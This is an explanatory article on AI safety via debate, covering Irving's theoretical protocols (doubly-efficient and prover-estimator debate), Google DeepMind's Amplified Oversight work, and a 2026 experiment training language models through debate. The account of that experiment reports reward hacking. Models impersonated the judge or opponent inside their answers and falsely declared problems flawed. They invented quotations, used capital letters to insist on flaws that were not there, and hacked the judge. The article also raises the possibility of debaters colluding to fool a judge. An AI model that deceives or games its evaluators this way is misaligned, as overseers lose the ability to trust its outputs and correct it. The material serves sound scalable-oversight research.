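Filan worried that a debater that learned a lot about the judge could use that knowledge to manipulate them. Irving answered that he would not feel very safe if his only protection from a malicious debater was that it misunderstood people. He wanted debate to be safe because honesty wins when both sides play well. That is a reasonable standard, but it leaves no other protection if honesty doesn't win, and nobody had yet tested whether it does in full debates between models.

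Irving also accepted that this kind of research could make AI more dangerous. A method for training very capable systems with little human feedback makes them easier to supervise, but it also makes them more capable. He defended the work by arguing that people's understanding of AI had to keep pace with what it could do, and said he saw no way to achieve that without taking this risk.

### Doubly-efficient debate

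Irving's main theoretical work on debate at DeepMind was *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, written with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras and released on 27 November 2023. It addressed a weakness in Theorem 1, which gives the honest debater unlimited computing power. That debater might have to try every possible solution to win, which no real system could do.

The new protocols are "doubly efficient" because the honest debater and the judge both need only limited effort. In the table below, T is the number of steps needed to solve the problem without having to convince anyone.

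| | 2018 theorem | 2023 protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's work | Unlimited | About T log T steps, slightly more than solving the problem alone |
| Dishonest debater's work | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Human judgements needed | May grow as a power of T | A fixed number, however large T is |
| People may disagree | Not covered | Covered, if small errors do not change the result much |

The simplest protocol works like this:

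1. Alice does the whole task and writes down every step.
2. Bob picks one step that he says is wrong and points to the earlier steps it depends on.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else. Alice wins if it is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Suppose Alice, a model, drafts a long contract in which a misplaced comma could cost millions. An expert would only have to read the part that Bob challenges. Every challenge fails if the draft is sound, but if it contains a mistake, Bob can find it by going through the steps himself, which takes about as much work as doing the task. Extra computing power does not help Alice lie, because her mistake has to be in one of the steps she wrote down.

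The paper also gives a reason for having two debaters. A theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that an all-powerful machine can convince a limited checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE without an opponent. But the proof needs an exact mathematical description of the whole computation, so it fails if some of the steps are human judgements, which nobody can write out as a formula. Competition between two debaters still works in that case.

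People often disagree, so a step may not have one right answer. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, which must exclude any study with clearly flawed methods. For a borderline study, Alice estimates what share of people would call it flawed, say 75%. Each debater then supplies a random number without seeing the other's, and the two numbers are combined so that the study has a 75% chance of being counted as flawed. Neither debater can control the result, so Alice can no longer claim an unlikely run of results, such as a hundred heads in a row. If Bob thinks 75% is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge asks a sample of people. Alice wins if their answers are close enough to her estimate.

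This version works well only if small errors in the estimates have little effect on the final answer, as with an average. It doesn't work well for finding whether an odd or even number of people said yes, because one wrong answer changes the result. The honest side is also guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, although repeating the debate and taking the majority result can raise this.

Under the theorem, the number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the task, but it can still be enormous. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step would take about 20 million human answers, even if errors did not grow at all on the way to the final result. Theorists rarely try to make such constants small, and the researchers' computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. Still, the theorem gives little indication of how many judgements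 a real debate would need.

The new protocols also cover fewer tasks than Theorem 1. Alice has to write out all her work, so they apply only to tasks that people could have checked in full with enough time, while Theorem 1 also covers computations far too long to write out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open whether any protocol can handle some of those computations while keeping the honest debater's work manageable. Giving both debaters unlimited computing power again brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

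The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and those judgements must be sound. The protocol can work when people disagree, but not when most of them get a question wrong. The result was still purely theoretical, and the slides for *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* listed such biases, obfuscated arguments and experiments on language models as future work.

### Leaving for government

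Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 to join the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, as a research director. He later wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he started there in April 2024. In the institute's *third progress report*, Hogarth (2024) recalled a possible recruit telling him the previous July that he might hire some good people but perhaps never someone like Irving.

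Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. Every existing method still had major problems, many of them known for years, that had to be solved before anyone could rely on it. He also thought too few people were working on coordination between companies and governments. He told *TIME* in 2024 that even companies that wanted to put safety before economic pressures could not easily do so. All but one of the people he asked for advice thought AISI was the better choice.

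The risk he had accepted in 2022 had also begun to bother him. He still thought safety work inside AI companies was often worth doing even if it sped up progress, but he found the arguments for this "uneasy to live in day to day". He was relieved to do work he was confident was good overall.

When Irving left, he believed he was giving up technical safety research for policy, because most of the research he wanted to do seemed to need a large company's models and computers. In *Reflections on AISI* he called this "a bad take" and said there was far more room for independent research than he had realised. He became the institute's chief scientist. In 2026 he moved back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and co-founded Resolution, which first launched as Sequent.

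## What did the Amplified Oversight team keep from debate, and what has it found?

Google DeepMind kept working on debate after Irving left. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 post about training language models through debate, appeared under the Amplified Oversight team's name. The team's connection with Irving's Scalable Alignment Team is only partly documented. The clearest link is Jonah Brown-Cohen, who wrote *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* with Irving in 2023 and co-wrote the research described in the 2026 post. Another is Vladimir Mikulik, who worked with Irving on GopherCite. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues list him as a member of Google DeepMind's Rater Assist team.

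In October 2024, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan named amplified oversight as one of their group's three big bets of the previous year and a half (*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*). That puts its start in about spring 2023, while Irving was still there. They listed a "scalable oversight" subteam but did not mention the Scalable Alignment Team, so it is unclear whether Google DeepMind renamed Irving's team, merged it into another or built a new one, and when it adopted the present name.

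Shah and colleagues defined the goal as supervision "as close as possible to that of a human with complete understanding" of all the AI's reasons for an output, even when the AI has a broad range of superhuman abilities. They meant supervising any single situation well, so they avoided the word "scalable", which could suggest covering huge numbers of situations, as a monitoring system does.

### Debates without training

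Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether existing language models could judge arguments by stronger ones. They took 128 two-choice questions from each of nine tasks and made about five million calls to the models. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones, and the main comparison was between three ways of reaching a verdict:

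- **Direct answering:** the judge answers alone.
- **Consultancy:** one model argues for an answer that the researchers assign to it, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question it.
- **Debate:** two models argue for opposite answers, normally over three rounds.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that consultancy was easy to beat, because half the consultants were defending a wrong answer with nobody to contradict them. Direct answering was harder to beat. When only the debaters could read the article the questions were about, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but judges did even better when they could read the article themselves.

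On text questions where the debaters had no extra information, GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with debate than alone (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and the weakest and strongest judges did worse with debate. Three rounds of debate were no better than one, although in the 2018 theory extra rounds let a judge settle harder questions.

Debate looked better when the arguing model chose its own side, as it would in real training. When the model chose the wrong answer, judges noticed much more often if a second model argued against it. But they were also somewhat less likely to accept a right answer when a second model argued against it.

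The judges could not ask questions during a debate, a rule Irving had called plainly wrong in 2022. Kenton and colleagues kept it because Khan and colleagues had found no benefit from letting judges ask.

They considered the results weakly promising. Shah and colleagues sounded more disappointed three months later. Theory suggested debate should be about as good as giving the judge the article, but it was significantly worse. They had also found only limited evidence that stronger debaters made judges much more accurate, which they said "we really need" for debate to succeed in the long run. They thought the arguments were quite good and the models were just bad at judging them. They planned to train the judges to be better stand-ins for people, and then to train the debaters.

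### Help for human raters

The Rater Assist team took up much of what Irving and Askell had asked social scientists to do in 2019. One member, the cognitive scientist Sophie Bridgers, had studied how people learn to exploit loopholes. In the talk *Scalable Oversight* (2024), Bridgers gave the example of a parent who wants to see nothing on the floor and comes back to find every toy piled on the bed.

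Bridgers and colleagues described two ways to combine people and AI. In rater assistance, a person judges an AI's output with help from another AI, which points out flaws or does part of the checking. In hybridization, people and AI raters work separately, and the system combines their judgements based on which is likely to be more reliable on each item. Both depend on answers to questions that psychologists and education researchers already study, such as how to help people reason without making them trust the helper too much or too little.

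This continues the 2019 programme's interest in human judgement, but drops the contest between debaters. An assistant that criticises an answer does part of what a debate opponent would do, but nobody is assigned to rebut the assistant if its criticism is wrong. Three of the team's six members, Tian Huey Teh, Rory Greig and Lili Janzer, were later joint first authors on the 2026 training paper, in which people do not judge the debates.

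### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen also continued to work with Irving, who was by then at the UK's AI Security Institute, on the problem of obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find. Doubly-efficient debate had avoided the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets her break it into parts again. Bob then only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, which is easier than finding the flaw.

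1. Alice states an answer, and Bob estimates how likely it is to be right.
2. Alice breaks her claim into a few parts, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks one part and says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right.
4. She breaks that part down further, and Bob gives new probabilities. If these imply that his earlier figure was wrong in the direction she named, she gains points. If they imply the opposite, she loses points.
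5. They repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

Suppose an argument has ten parts and both debaters know that exactly one is false, but not which. Under the old rules, Bob would have to choose a part to attack and would be wrong nine times in ten. Now he can say that the whole argument is certainly false, while each part is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks a part and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points if the part is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is zero, so hiding the flaw doesn't help her.

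Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob always has such a strategy and needs computation comparable to Alice's to carry it out. But their construction uses the true answers, which nobody has in a real case, so training would have to find the strategy another way. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of parts in each round, so that number must stay small.

The protocol makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can defeat a good argument by doubting every part a little. She can be sure of winning only if she knows the answer to every part and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the conclusion. For example, a claim that most studies support a drug can be stable. If two thirds of them do, the claim still holds even if nearly a sixth of all the studies turn out to be wrong. A long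 proof that fails if any step fails is not stable. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol will reject it. Safety does not depend on stability, since Bob can beat a false argument whether or not it is stable.

Even stable arguments could require many debates to train on. The number needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ to the power *d*, where *d* is the number of rounds and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to its parts. In the drug example, ρ is 4, so ten rounds would take about a million debates.

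Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explained that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence for the truth. They left open how often people can find such evidence and recognise that it is independent. In the comments, Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title a bit misleading, and Irving agreed with her comment. Jacob Pfau thought the result should reassure most people who knew about the problem, since it showed that obfuscation does not necessarily let a liar win. Barnes replied that her concern had always been how to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. She did not think the protocol solved her original examples.

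The first version of the main theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026.

### Training with an opponent

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train language models through debate, using a much simpler game. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an LLM judge's verdicts supply the training reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to rely on such judges more and more. No program can fully check whether code is easy to maintain, for example, and people cannot quickly read a model's work when it runs to millions of tokens. But fooling an LLM judge is often easier than doing the task, which leads to reward hacking.

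The researchers used competition mathematics because they could check the answers. They kept the true answers out of debate training and used them only to measure the results. Each debate had four steps:

1. Alice writes a solution and a final answer.
2. Bob reads it and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times.
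4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight votes that she wins, and Bob gets the rest.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles and learned from both. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The debaters' model started slightly below that rate but soon exceeded it.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of rewarding Alice. In one, the judge read her solution without a critique. In the other, a program checked her answer against the correct one.

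| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate was better than the judge alone, but they admitted this was overconfident because they had treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

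The researchers put more weight on what happened after the peak. With the judge alone, Alice's accuracy soon began to fall while her reward kept rising, but with debate her accuracy levelled off. That stability would be valuable on tasks with no answer key, where developers cannot see when to stop training. However, part of the difference may be due to the researchers making the model learn four times more slowly in the debate runs to keep the game stable.

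In the transcripts, Alice fooled the judge when she had no opponent by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, taking an authoritative tone, or declaring the problem flawed. About 90% of her solutions contained the impersonations 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but most of these tricks did not develop.

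Bob developed tricks instead. The usual instructions told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because he earned points only when the judge rejected Alice's answer. Some of his critiques correctly identified steps Alice had skipped. In others, he quibbled over the wording of the problem or used bold type and capital letters to insist that there was a catastrophic flaw. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. A word limit prevented this but left Bob little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

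A further experiment suggests that Bob's honesty would not have been enough. The researchers kept Alice fixed and trained Bob on true answers. He learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying whether her solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The researchers suspected that the judge was too hard to persuade, or too inconsistent, for Bob to learn from. A debater that could learn to recognise wrong answers had trouble convincing the judge, even though debate is supposed to work because refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

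In early tests with the normal judge, a third turn, in which Alice answered Bob, made no difference. It helped when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The third turn then brought Alice's accuracy nearly back to the level she reached with the normal judge and two turns. But the arguments were not what the researchers had hoped for, as Bob invented quotations and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations.

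They also tried instructing Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, sometimes revealing this with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". She then learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem earned more reward. This happened with and without Bob. The researchers considered the test mild; a model that had learned to deceive during training might be much harder to correct.

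### How the game has changed

| | 2018 proposal | 2026 training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A person, or a model that predicts people's verdicts | A weaker language model that never changes |
| Answers | Both debaters commit to one, and may agree | Only Alice gives one |
| Must a debater oppose the truth? | No | Bob earns points only if the judge rejects Alice, even when she is right |
| Turns | As many as the question needs, up to a limit | Two, or three in some runs |
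| People's job | Judge debates | Write the rules, audit the results and improve the protocol |

Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid rewarding a system specifically for fooling people. The 2026 game rewards Bob for doing so whenever Alice is right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this and compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney. They consider his lies part of the protocol working correctly, because they keep only Alice's first answer after training.

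But Alice and Bob are the same network, so the model that people would use has also practised attacking correct solutions. Faulty rewards can teach a model bad habits that spread to its other behaviour, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton use debate mainly to prevent that spread. Bob's habits might spread in the same way, but the experiments measured only mathematical accuracy and how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues left deception to future work.

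Limiting debate to two turns also gives up much of the power of the 2018 theory. A debate of that length reaches only the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, far below PSPACE unless the two classes are equal. Two turns are too few to narrow a long argument down to one small step. The judge also has to rule on Alice's final answer, which could be right even if her reasoning is flawed, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. Two-turn debate therefore falls short of supervision that takes account of all the AI's reasons.

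### Two views of the evidence

Brown-Cohen and Kenton see "substantial promise" in debate training. They want to try it on tasks without clear right answers, perhaps using a stronger model's verdicts in place of known correct answers, and to reduce Bob's judge hacking. They also note that debate works, even in theory, only if both sides try their hardest to win. Models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so the team wants to start with models that do not collude and train them in a way that prevents them from learning to.

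Irving was less hopeful, telling 80,000 Hours that no method in use definitely works at scale. Reed, who interviewed him, says they recorded the conversation on 29 June 2026. The training paper came out in August, so Irving was not responding to it.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton share Irving's concern about training against a fixed judge. They suspect that a model trained hard enough against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something is added to prevent this. Irving made a similar point about Go, where a program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength learns habits that beat that opponent but lose badly to a strong one. He had noticed the same thing in his own play after facing too many weak opponents.

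They differ in how much they expect to learn from present models. Irving thinks AI may start to behave differently as it passes human ability, and all the existing evidence comes from before that point. People can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points, which present models cannot do. He told 80,000 Hours that the AI companies' mix of character training, AI-assisted supervision and close monitoring could work, but that there was no strong argument that it would.

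Irving still saw value in having an opponent. His example was Lyndon Johnson, who as Senate majority leader would watch people leave the chamber and call a vote when the numbers briefly favoured him. Irving said a second Johnson on the other side could have told everyone what the first was doing and got the rule changed.
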